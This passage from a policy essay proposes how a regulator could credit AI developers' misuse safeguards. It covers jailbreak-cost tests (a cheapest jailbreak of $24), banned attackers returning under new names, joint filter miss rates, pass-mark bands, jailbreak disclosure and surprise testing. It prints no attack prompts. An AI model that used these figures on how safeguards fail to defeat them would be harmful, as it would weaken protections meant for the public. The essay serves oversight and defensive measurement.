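A developer's own model could reflect that effort, but small changes to its assumptions can produce large changes in credit. If banned users in the example return under new names until they have made 100 attempts, the share of attackers stopped falls from 77% to about 7%. The developer knows more than the regulator about how often banned users return, and it saves money if it assumes few do. Banks had a similar incentive to underestimate losses, but supervisors could at least compare the banks' estimates with years of defaults.

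The best compromise for now seems to be a fixed table that developers have a limited right to improve on. The developer would start by assuming that its filters share half of their misses, which gives a joint miss rate of 2.6%. Independent testers would then attack both filters together. If three of 300 attempts got through, the upper bound on the joint miss rate would be about 2.6%, no better than the default. If 12 of 1,000 got through, the bound would be about 1.9%, and the developer could claim more credit. The regulator would choose the testers and fix the number of attempts per attacker, and the cap would still apply.

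### Haircuts or a pass mark

One could object that these percentages give false precision. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that testers' attacks can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but relating this to overall risk needs more research. The drop from 77% to 7% in the example illustrates the problem. An official who sees "55%" in a table may forget how many guesses went into it.

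A pass-or-fail test avoids some of this difficulty. The regulator specifies an attacker, and a safeguard that withstands it gets full credit, as a qualified pump does in a reactor's accident analysis. The test can also include a safety margin. Google DeepMind suggests giving testers full knowledge of the safeguards or loosening the filters' settings to make the system easier to attack. A safeguard that still holds under those conditions has some margin, and the regulator doesn't need to express it as a percentage.

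But a pass mark is also a number, and an error near it matters more. If safeguards have to withstand 40 hours of expert attack, a developer that reaches 41 gets full credit and one that reaches 39 gets none, even though the difference may be due to luck. Developers would also have no reason to far exceed the mark. If the regulator sets it very high to be safe, few developers will try to reach it. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

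The published results suggest using a pass mark with a few broad bands above it. The cheapest jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests cost $24, while the two best-protected models withstood all attacks costing up to about $14,000. With differences this large, a regulator doesn't need to distinguish 55% from 60%. It could give no credit if a jailbreak costs less than $1,000, a 25% reduction if it costs up to $10,000, and a 50% reduction above that. Two of the four models would get no credit and two would be in the top band. These bands would replace the estimated share of attackers stopped, but expiry, the cap and the limits on pathways would still apply.

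Even the top band would not cover all the novice attackers in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Those attackers have up to $30,000, and FAR.AI's result applies only up to about half that amount. To claim protection against all of them, a developer would have to pay for a longer test.

### Data for setting the numbers

Setting haircuts from evidence would require records that developers mostly don't publish. To estimate how often filters fail together, the regulator needs every filter's result on each attempt, because it can't tell from separate miss rates which misses coincide. It also needs to know how many attempts real attackers make and how often banned users return, which developers could estimate from their account records.

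To estimate λ, developers would have to record when each safeguard was first defeated and when it was repaired. One developer's records wouldn't be enough, because a developer that sees four defeats in a year could plausibly have a true rate of anywhere from about one to ten. Pooling records from ten similar developers with 40 defeats between them would narrow the range to roughly three to five each, provided they don't all count the same jailbreak.

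Some of these records depend on people outside the companies. Researchers who discover a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to tell the developer, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Unreported defeats make the estimated rate too low and the credit too generous. A regulator could protect researchers who report in good faith and keep their reports confidential until the developer has fixed the flaw.

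The regulator would then have to compare the credit it gave with how the safeguards performed afterwards. If safeguards with a 28% haircut are found broken in half of surprise tests, the haircut is too small. Surprise tests are better for this than reported incidents, because a safeguard can be broken for months before anyone exploits it.
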